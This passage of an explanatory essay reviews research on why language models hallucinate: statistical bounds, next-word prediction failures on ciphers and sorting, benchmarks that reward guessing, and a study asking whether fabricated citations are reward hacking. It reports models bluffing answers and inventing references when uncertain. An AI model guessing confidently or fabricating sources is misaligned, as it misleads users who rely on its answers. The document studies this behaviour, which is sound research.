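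A direct test on a commercial model would require counting the facts that appear only once in its pretraining text, which is difficult because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Kalai and Vempala expected experiments to be easier with artificial data, where each fact has one standard form.

### Objections to the assumptions

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training data, but they expect real data to make hallucination worse, because real text is full of mistakes and myths that models repeat. The assumption is therefore less of a weakness than it may seem. It does limit what anyone can conclude from a single hallucination, since a false statement may be copied from the training text.

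Calibration is a more serious issue. Kalai and Vempala reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which the base version of GPT-4 is well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and the version after reinforcement learning is less so. The chart supports the assumption of calibration for base models, although choosing between four given answers differs from writing freely. The poorer calibration after reinforcement learning also means that the bound may be uninformative about the chatbots people use, because a large calibration error δ can reduce the minimum to zero.

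Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that the crucial condition for hallucination is how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, not calibration. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that produces such statements will very probably hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated, and more data alone cannot prevent this. Poor calibration therefore helps only to the extent that it keeps the model closer to statements in its training data. If they are right, the training objective matters because it produces models that go beyond their data, and another objective with the same effect would also lead to hallucination.

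They also note that the framework counts a statement as true if the source of the training data could have produced it, and as a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as false.

The most directly challenged assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala acknowledged its limits, noting that some people eat the same lunch every day and that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the assumption, together with the rarity of true statements, leaves almost no room for a model to discover anything. In science, existing knowledge makes some untested ideas much more plausible than others. If each idea a model proposes has a 20% chance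 of being right, the model should make one discovery for every four falsehoods.

They trained models to propose both chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once consistently led to more discoveries. The share of such facts therefore seems to indicate how far a model will go beyond its data. How many of the resulting outputs are false depends on the subject, and for birthdays nearly all of them are.

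### The five questions for hallucination and next-word prediction

1. When did someone first publish the explanation? General criticisms of maximum-likelihood training date from 2015, and the imitation argument from 2021. Kalai and Vempala published the statistical account in November 2023, and Kalai and colleagues added the is-it-valid bound in September 2025.
2. When did someone first report the behavior? Karpathy described a made-up web address in May 2015. Reports from captioning and translation followed by 2018, and from summarization in 2020. The explanations of false facts are all post hoc.
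3. How specific was the forecast? The 2021 argument predicted that the problem would persist at any scale but gave no rates. The later theory gives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, based on how many of them appear once in training.
4. Did the training objective carry the inference? To a large extent, because fitting the distribution of text leads to calibration. The inference also needs facts that follow no pattern and a model that goes beyond its data.
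5. What result would have counted against the explanation? A calibrated base model that rarely hallucinated about arbitrary facts, despite a high share of once-seen facts in its training data, would have contradicted the theory. Invented references do not, because the theory sets only a minimum.

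## An experiment that derived failures from next-word prediction in advance

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues started from next-word prediction, worked out which tasks it should make difficult, and then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on those tasks. The theorists of hallucination, by contrast, started from a well-known fault and worked back to the training objective. In the paper's title, "autoregression" means next-word prediction, and the "embers" are traces of it that remain when people use a model for something else.

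The team's "teleological" approach starts from the problem that a system developed to solve. Biologists reason this way about Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds each year and retrieves them months later. These habits suggest that the bird should have a good memory for places, and in experiments it remembers locations better than the scrub jay, which depends less on hidden food. For a language model, the problem is to predict the next word of Internet text using a neural network.

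McCoy and colleagues concede that this style of explanation can be incomplete or misleading, citing Gould and Lewontin, who attacked its use in biology. Thomas Griffiths, one of McCoy's coauthors, defended Bayesian models of the mind against a similar charge in 2012.

### Deriving the hypotheses

Most of the tasks have a single right answer that a simple rule produces, such as reversing a list of words. Someone who follows the rule will do equally well whatever the words are. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would not:

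- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare tasks of the same difficulty.
- Models will do better when the correct answer is probable text.
- Models will sometimes do better when the input is probable text, but this effect will be weaker.

They derived these hypotheses from Bayes' theorem. A model trained to continue text should favor the output with the highest probability given the input, and that probability is:

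P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

When the task is to decode a message, P(input | output) measures how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and P(output) measures how likely that answer is to appear in ordinary text. P(input) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behavior should resemble the result of this calculation, not that the model performs it.

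One of their examples uses rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The correct answer was a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". In rot-13 the two words become "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose the model rates the fit of "chanted" at 0.9 and that of "changed" at 0.05, and that "changed" is 100 times more common in such a sentence. The two products are then:

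chanted: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

changed: 0.05 × 100 = 5

The wrong word comes out more than five times as likely as the right one. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the fit of "changed" would be zero, and its frequency would make no difference. The prediction therefore assumes that the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, which does not follow from the training objective.

The other hypotheses come from asking when a model will estimate fit poorly. A model trained on few examples of a task will estimate fit badly. It will also have learned less about rare inputs, but this matters only if the task requires knowledge about the particular input. Neural networks often handle unfamiliar inputs well, so the team expected input rarity to have weaker effects.

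### Decoding a cipher

The team varied how probable the answer was by taking 100 sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffling the altered sentences. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They encoded all three sets in rot-13, told the models the rule and showed them an example. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

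In a second test, the team predicted which mistake the models would make. They replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible one, as with "chanted", and expected the models to restore the original. Both models produced the expected wrong sentence more often than the correct one. The models could have decoded each sentence wrongly in many ways, so this prediction was riskier than predicting only lower accuracy.

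Shift ciphers also come in 25 versions, one for each number of places a letter can move, so common and rare versions of the same task can be compared. In C4, a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. People use a shift of 1 to explain the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1, 76% on a shift of 3 and at least 50% on a shift of 13. On every other shift it scored below 3%. It got only 2% on a shift of 2, which is no harder than a shift of 3.

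When GPT-4 failed on rare shifts, it often produced famous text. For example, it decoded a message about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the derivation, because a model that cannot decode the message can rely on little except how common each possible answer is.

GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which does not fit the prediction, because 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. The team suggested that GPT-4's training text might contain a different mix of documents from C4.

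### Sorting, with a comparison that should show no effect

The sorting task tests the hypothesis about common tasks more strictly, because the hypothesis also implies that some pairs of tasks should be equally easy. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear at similar rates. If the hypothesis is right, models should sort words much better in alphabetical order than in reverse, but sort numbers about equally well in either direction.

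| Task | Mentions in C4 | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in alphabetical order | 95,942 | 76% | 80% |
| Words in reverse alphabetical order | 629 | 15% | 32% |
| Numbers in ascending order | 21,562 | 66% | 82% |
| Numbers in descending order | 31,378 | 58% | 80% |

Both models were much worse at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order, but neither showed a statistically significant difference between sorting numbers in ascending and descending order. If backward sorting were hard for the models in general, they should have done worse on descending numbers too.

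The evidence for the hypothesis about inputs was weaker. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences in rot-13 and 11% of shuffled ones, but the probability of the input had no significant effect on its performance in three other tasks. In counting, two of the four comparisons differed slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction. For example, GPT-4 counted emojis a little better than letters, although emojis are rarer. The team could not explain this.

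### What happened in newer models

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Accuracy was significantly lower for less probable answers in nearly every comparison. The exceptions were Gemini's cipher decoding, which scored zero throughout, and Claude 3's performance on acronyms. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, though it still did especially well on a shift of 13.

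A harder case was o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave a preview version some of the same tasks. The two frequency effects fared differently:

- **Probable answers.** The effect persisted. On the cipher, o1 scored 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. Both scores were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's 38.
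- **Common tasks.** The effect mostly disappeared at first, as o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. It returned when the team made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i".

The length of o1's reasoning gave further evidence. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% when joining the first letters of words and 99.9% when joining the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter task, which is rarer.

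Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied step-by-step reasoning more closely by having GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time. Its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the word was, and was again unusually high for a shift of 13. But accuracy tended to fall as the shift grew, then rose again for shifts of 20 to 25, because moving 25 places back is the same as moving one place forward. Neither frequency hypothesis had predicted this pattern, which suggests that GPT-4 made a small error at some of its steps, so longer calculations failed more often.

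Rare shifts are still difficult to decode. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), automatically written instructions improved decoding more on rare shifts than on common ones, possibly because the instructions explained what to do at the end of the alphabet.

Counting has changed more. In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at counting words correlated more strongly with how common the total was in web text (rank correlation 0.84) than with how large it was (0.70). It could count 30 letters correctly and then answer "30" when there were 29. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items in sequences of increasing length. The models typically counted almost perfectly up to some limit (median 50 items) and then failed abruptly. Claude Fable 5 was right at nearly every length up to 317, whether or not the total was a round number. Past their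 limits, the models' wrong answers were often round numbers, which looks like the old bias toward common answers returning once a model loses count.

Reasoning did not help much here, unlike o1's training on the earlier tasks. In 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, turning it on left the median limit unchanged. Dai and Fan suggest that models cannot use written reasoning to keep track of identical items because nothing in the text shows which item a note refers to. The frequency of numbers therefore explains some of the mistakes in newer models, but not the point at which counting starts to fail.

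### How much of this was prediction?

McCoy and colleagues say that, in most of the experiments, they started from the training problem, inferred a likely strategy, predicted a behavior from it, and only then ran a test. Their 2023 preprint presented the hypotheses and results together, so readers have to rely on their account of the order.

The team chose at least one test after finding only small effects of input probability. They looked for a task where the effect should be large and chose recalling the birthdays of public figures. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most-mentioned people and 23% of the least-mentioned. That result follows from the hypothesis, but it also follows from the statistical account of hallucination, and anyone who knows that a model has to learn each birthday separately would expect it.

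The order of events is clearer for the later models. McCoy and colleagues submitted the journal paper in December 2023, and the version of Claude 3 they tested dates from February 2024. The hypotheses had been public since September 2023, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit Claude 3 or o1. But GPT-4 had already shown the effects, so expecting them in Claude 3 was partly extrapolation, even though the argument from next-word prediction would have led to the same forecast.

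The argument gave no definite forecast for o1. The paper's introduction says that training for reasoning might weaken the effects, but that o1 might still show them because its training probably included next-word prediction. After the tests, the team called both the improvement and the remaining effects consistent with its approach. A large effect, a small one or none could have fit. Only a reversal, with o1 doing better on improbable answers than on probable ones, would have been hard to explain. As with the reward signals behind GPT-4o, a forecaster needed to know how strongly each part of training would shape the result.

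Some of the failures also had precedents. Razeghi and colleagues reported in 2022 that models do arithmetic better with numbers that are common in their training text. McKenzie and colleagues had found that models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often correct it, much like changing "chanted" to "changed". Others had already noticed that GPT-4 counts badly. These reports make the general direction of the results less surprising, but the derivation does not depend on them, and they would not have led anyone to compare sorted words with sorted numbers.

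Rival explanations account for some of the results equally well. Almost any theory in which models learn from practice implies that they will do better on common tasks. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, attribute success on common ciphers to memorization. They asked GPT-4o to decode 25 texts made of real words and 25 made of nonsense words:

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
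|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

GPT-4o may have memorized how real words look under a shift of 3. That would explain why the common shift gave it no advantage with nonsense words, which is unexpected under the hypothesis about common tasks. But memorization explains less well why real words helped so much at shifts of 6 and 9, which are rare in web text. A preference for probable answers explains that easily. The samples are too small to show which explanation is right, and the two overlap, since McCoy and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4 memorized the rot-13 forms of some words.

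The results are strongest as evidence against the view that a model that can decode a cipher has learned its rule. If GPT-4 had learned the rule, it should have decoded shuffled sentences as well as ordinary ones, and a shift of 2 as well as a shift of 3. The results are weaker evidence that next-word prediction in particular caused the failures. The journal version concedes that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favor high-probability answers, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. To show that next-word prediction made a difference, researchers would have to train a comparable model on the same text with another objective.

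### The five questions for failures derived from next-word prediction

1. When did someone first publish the explanation? McCoy and colleagues published it in September 2023, together with their first results. It was public before they tested Claude 3 and o1.
2. When did someone first report the behavior? Related effects in arithmetic were known by 2022, and models that correct typos when asked to copy text were known by 2023. The cipher and sorting results appeared alongside the hypotheses.
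3. How specific was the forecast? It gave the direction of each comparison and, in one cipher test, the wrong answer to expect. It did not say how large the effects would be or how far training for reasoning would reduce them.
4. Did the training objective carry the inference? Mostly, when combined with the statistics of Internet text and the premise that models learn tasks imperfectly. Other objectives for modeling text would probably lead to the same predictions.
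5. What result would have counted against the explanation? Equal accuracy on probable and improbable answers would have, provided the model still made plenty of mistakes. A perfect score would not, because the hypotheses concern which tasks are harder and not which are impossible.

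## Hallucination explained by accuracy-only grading

The second standard explanation of hallucination addresses why models still invent facts after post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models, most of which give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

### When guessing pays

When only a correct answer earns a point, a model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, because at least one answer has some chance of earning the point. The same is true for models that can search the web when the search doesn't settle the question.

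A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average:

p − L × (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses L points, guessing has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, and a model that is 30% sure can expect 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points from guessing, so it should abstain. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and errors earn zero, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% sure.

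Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, two models might each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If one guesses on those 40, it can expect 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, while the other abstains and gets 60 right and none wrong. The model that guesses wins on accuracy, 72 to 60, but loses 44 to 60 if each error subtracts a point.

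### From exams to chatbots

Examiners have long used this rule. Kalai and colleagues list tests that penalize wrong answers or once did, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. On a five-option question, a quarter-point penalty puts the threshold at 20%, which is the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. Candidates usually know the penalty in advance and can decide which questions to leave blank.

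Engineers studied the same trade-off in machines. In 1970 C. K. Chow analyzed how a recognition system should balance errors against rejections, the cases it declines to classify. In 2021 Xin and colleagues applied the idea to language processing in *The Art of Abstention*.

Some question-answering benchmarks also included questions that a system should decline. In 2018 the second version of SQuAD, a reading test for machines, added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying passage did not answer. The grading in effect treated "no answer" as one more response that could be right or wrong, so it rewarded a system for noticing that the passage lacked an answer, but not for admitting doubt about a question that had one.

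In April 2023, John Schulman of OpenAI applied the argument to chatbots in a talk on truthfulness. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's case with some additions. Goldberg's notes describe a possible training reward that is very high for correct answers, fairly low for abstaining and strongly negative for errors. This puts the examiner's penalty into the training objective. Goldberg warned that such a reward is hard to get right, because the model might learn to say "I don't know" too often.

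By then hallucination was a well-known problem. Nobody seems to have used the guessing rule to predict that language models would bluff before people saw them do it, although the rule was decades old and simple to calculate.

Kalai and colleagues published the benchmark version in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised paper in April 2026. They acknowledge that error penalties are an old idea and that others had noticed the problem with right-or-wrong grading. They added an explanation of why special tests had not solved hallucination. They compare hallucination with a chatbot's habit of starting answers with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with a single test, because dropping the word hardly affects any other score. But a model trained to stop guessing loses points on nearly every major benchmark, and one extra test for hallucination does little to make up for that.

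They therefore want the main benchmarks to use what they call an open rubric, in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. Benchmarks usually use a closed rubric, in which the model isn't given these rules.

### What the benchmarks reward

To see how common accuracy-only grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of these, SWE-bench, tests whether models can fix real software problems and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty fix. The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some false statements gets 5 or 6.

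The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, but they suit an argument about the scores that developers care about most. Some tests do credit abstaining. HELM, a large collection of evaluations, includes questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, but these questions are not on the leaderboard that HELM lists first.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows that a cautious model can lose points under accuracy-only grading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered almost every question, while GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them.

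| Model | Instructions about scoring | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | No penalty, so make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | No penalty, so make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy despite making more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini moved slightly ahead. It answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed as accurate as before, it was right on about one in eleven of the questions it had previously declined. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to have been fairly good at skipping questions it would have gotten wrong.

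An earlier comparison, in Kalai and colleagues' 2025 announcement, gave somewhat different figures. GPT-5-mini with reasoning turned on abstained on 52% of questions and answered 22% correctly. The older o4-mini was again slightly more accurate, at 24%.

### A remedy that loses on accuracy

The largest experiment in the *Nature* paper tests whether a developer would want to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models in February 2026. Each cell below gives the average score without the method, then with it.

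| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

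The method lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the method helped every model, with and without a penalty.

The gains in accuracy need careful interpretation because the researchers changed the method for the condition in which errors carry no penalty. Abstaining is pointless there, so each model picked the better of its two answers instead. The third column of scores therefore shows the benefit of a second attempt, not of abstaining. The second column shows that a penalty was enough to make the original method worthwhile, even when the models hadn't been told about it. Stating the scoring has the separate advantage of letting a model guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't, so caution no longer lowers its accuracy.

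Without the method, the models responded to stated penalties, but not enough. Grok 4's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the questions mentioned the penalty. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Either the models were poor at estimating whether their answers were correct, or training had made them too prone to answering for the instructions to correct.

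These experiments show what accuracy-only grading rewards, but not whether it caused the guessing, because the researchers did not train or select any models. The explanation also depends on how strongly benchmark scores guide developers' choices. The scores plausibly have some influence, since companies advertise them, but testing this would require a developer to run the same project twice, choosing between model versions by accuracy in one run and by a score that penalizes wrong answers in the other.

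### Forecasts that reinforcement learning would help

Before anyone blamed hallucination on grading, some researchers expected reinforcement learning to reduce it. The 2021 argument about imitation, which traced invented facts to copying people who know more than the model, included this forecast. An agent that is consistently too confident or too cautious earns less reward, so reinforcement learning should push a model toward calibration. The forecast came with warnings that a good reward is hard to write, and that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model applies to correcting its confidence as much as to any other change. A model trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning could have the faults of either method, both or neither.

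Schulman reached a similar view in 2023. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he argued that fine-tuning on example answers can teach a model to make things up. If the examples include the title of a film the model has never encountered, they train it to answer questions even when it lacks the information. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Examples can teach the model to express doubt, but he thought it needed reinforcement learning to learn when to do so.

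Goldberg's reason was that the model produces its own answers during reinforcement learning, and invented ones will usually be wrong and earn low scores. In the long run, the model should learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain. However, training can't reward abstention if the model never says "I don't know", so Goldberg suggested first showing it some examples of abstaining.

Part of Schulman's account of fine-tuning has support. In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned a model on new information, hallucination could fall at first but later rose. The forecast about reinforcement learning fared worse, and some evidence against it was already public. A reader of Goldberg's notes pointed to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote. In that paper, models fine-tuned on examples hallucinated less than models that had also gone through RLHF. Another reader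 replied that this was true only of the largest model.

OpenAI had also reported, in March 2023, the drop in GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice exam after post-training. A right-or-wrong reward could have this effect. Suppose a model gives the four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and these match how often each is right. If it picks its answers at random in those proportions, it will be right 42% of the time:

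0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42

If the model always picks the first option, it will be right 60% of the time. Training on correctness alone therefore pushes the probability of that option toward 100%, even though it is still right only 60% of the time. OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for GPT-4, so this may not be what happened.

The GPT-4 result does not refute the forecast outright, because the two concern different kinds of calibration. The forecast was about whether a model would ask or abstain when it lacked information, while OpenAI measured the probabilities GPT-4 assigned when it had to choose one of four answers. Since the pretraining bound links good calibration to hallucination, a chart like OpenAI's could come from a model that bluffs more or one that bluffs less.

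According to The Decoder, Schulman himself acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers people would prefer but gave no good measure of how much better it was. He also said that human judges reward what sounds right and may lack the information to check it. Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to abstain only if a wrong answer earns a lower reward than an honest "I don't know".

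### Changing the training reward

Researchers have since tested this by changing the reward. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give each answer along with a number q for how likely it was to be right. Instead of rewarding correctness alone, they used:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 30% sure but states 100% confidence scores 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, averaging −0.4. If it states 30%, it scores 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, averaging 0.09. However much the model knows, it gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of being right.

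Ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness made the models' calibration worse, and the new reward made it better without reducing accuracy. This is stronger evidence about cause than a survey of benchmarks, because the researchers changed the reward and compared the results. It also shows why the 2021 and 2023 forecasts were incomplete, since the same training method can improve or damage calibration depending on what the reward measures.

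The reward credits honest confidence but not abstention, so the model still answers when it is only 30% sure. Users benefit only if the product shows the model's confidence or withholds answers below some threshold. *TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) rewarded abstention more directly, giving a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the examiner's penalty of 1. The resulting models hallucinated less than models trained with a reward that treated abstentions as errors.

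Both experiments concern the reward used in training. Kalai and colleagues mainly blame a less direct cause, the choices developers make after seeing benchmark scores. If a right-or-wrong reward produces guessing, choosing between model versions by right-or-wrong scores could plausibly produce it too. But the effect might be much weaker, because developers compare only a limited number of versions and have goals besides accuracy.

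### The same benchmarks, very different rates of guessing

If shared benchmarks were the main influence on guessing, leading models should guess at broadly similar rates. Data from late 2026 show a wide range. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience and reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

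The rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model answers anyway when it can't give the right answer. Artificial Analysis published the October figures below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
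| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

The published scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5, with a rate of 50%, answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, so the rate is not the share of its answers that were false. A wrong answer is also not always a guess, since a model may have learned something false and be confident in it. The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported rates of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. After the firm removed easy and public questions, added new ones and corrected others, Argon's rate fell to 4% with no change to the model. The gap between the two developers was large on both versions.

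All these companies face the same public benchmarks, so the benchmarks could explain why guessing is common but cannot explain why the rates differ so much. The differences must come from something particular to each company, such as its training rewards, its data or the importance it gives to accuracy.

OpenAI's own history supports the same conclusion. Computed as above, the guessing rate on SimpleQA without instructions fell from about 97% for o4-mini to 25% for GPT-5-mini. OpenAI made this reduction while most major benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. It also knew the explanation, since three of the four researchers behind the *Nature* paper work or have worked there, and its Model Spec ranks a wrong answer below no answer. Yet its newest models guess on more than half of the AA-Omniscience questions that they can't answer correctly.

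Some of the data fit the claim that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing well. Claude Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Carbon on accuracy, by roughly 65% to 58%, but Carbon wins by 54 to 48 when each error subtracts a point. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that Argon was 5 percentage points less accurate than an older Gemini model. Argon abstained on about 42% of those questions. If it could have guessed one in ten of them correctly, guessing would have recovered about 4 points. So caution does seem to lower a model's score on an accuracy leaderboard, as it did for Google.

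Benchmarks no longer all penalize caution either. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an overall index in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. For a model with Carbon's scores, an extra guess raises the index only if its chance of being right is above about 58%. This may have encouraged Google, but every other company has the same incentive.

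Accuracy-only grading still holds up as one of several pressures toward hallucination. As with GPT-4o's reward signals, a forecast would depend on how much weight each pressure had in training, which companies rarely publish.

### The five questions for hallucination and accuracy-only grading

1. When did someone first publish the explanation? The guessing rule is decades old. Goldberg discussed a training reward that penalizes errors in April 2023, and Kalai and colleagues blamed mainstream benchmarks in September 2025.
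2. When did someone first report the behavior? Reports of hallucination in text generators date from 2015, and OpenAI was measuring it in post-trained models by 2022. The grading explanation is post hoc.
3. How specific was the forecast? The rule gives an exact threshold for when guessing pays, but no one derived a rate of guessing for any model. The forecasts of 2021 and 2023 said that reinforcement learning should improve calibration, with reservations about the reward.
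4. Did the training objective carry the inference? A right-or-wrong reward leads directly to guessing. The benchmark version also depends on how far developers let such scores guide their choices, which differs between companies.
5. What result would have counted against the explanation? If models trained with a penalty for errors had guessed as often as models trained on correctness alone, the explanation would have been in trouble. Experiments in 2025 found the opposite. The wide range of rates in 2026 does count against the stronger claim that public benchmarks determine how much a model guesses.

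## A pre-registered test of incentives and fabricated citations

The next-word explanation of hallucination fits invented references poorly, because most published titles appear in many places. Fake references are also becoming more common in published research. The audit behind Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) found them in only one in 2,828 papers in 2023.

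Naboulsi (2026) tested an incentive explanation of this behavior in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* On May 27, 2026, before querying any model, Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, the statistical analysis and the rules for excluding data. The registration also included a title for the paper in case an experiment found nothing.

### Two explanations of a fake reference

Fabricated citations could come from limited ability or from training incentives. If ability is the cause, a model writes the most plausible substitute when it cannot retrieve the right reference, so fabrication should depend only on how hard a real citation is to produce. If incentives are the cause, models fabricate because training rewarded answers that looked sourced, and a fake reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. Kalai and colleagues, who blame accuracy-only grading for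 guessing, allow for both causes but do not separate them experimentally.

Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, a third each about US federal court cases, academic literature and medicine. Each third had 100 questions of each kind:

- **Well-known.** The source exists and many others cite it, as with a major Supreme Court decision.
- **Obscure but real.** The source exists, but only 2 to 49 other works cite it, so a model has probably not memorized it.
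- **Unanswerable.** No such source exists. Naboulsi searched four databases to make sure.

The obscure questions were meant to distinguish between the explanations. A model can't retrieve a source for either an obscure question or an unanswerable one, so if only ability matters, it should fabricate about equally on both. But only the obscure question has a real source, so an honest answer to it would differ from an honest answer to the unanswerable one. Naboulsi thought fabrication would be most tempting on the obscure questions and predicted that post-training would raise it most steeply there.

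The test used four checkpoints (saved versions) from each of three open model families: Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tulu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The checkpoints were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training, and the final release. All twelve answered every question under four prompts. The first prompt contained only the question. The others added a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, or a request for a longer answer, with no mention of sources.

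An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation. An answer with no citations counted as honest.

### Post-trained models cite far more

The estimated rate of fabrication on obscure questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases, and it rose on the other questions too. The table covers all questions and prompts. Its last column shows the share of answers with citations that had at least one fake citation.

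| Family | Answers with any citation, base → final | Answers with a fake citation, base → final | Share of citing answers with a fake, base → final |
|---|---|---|---|
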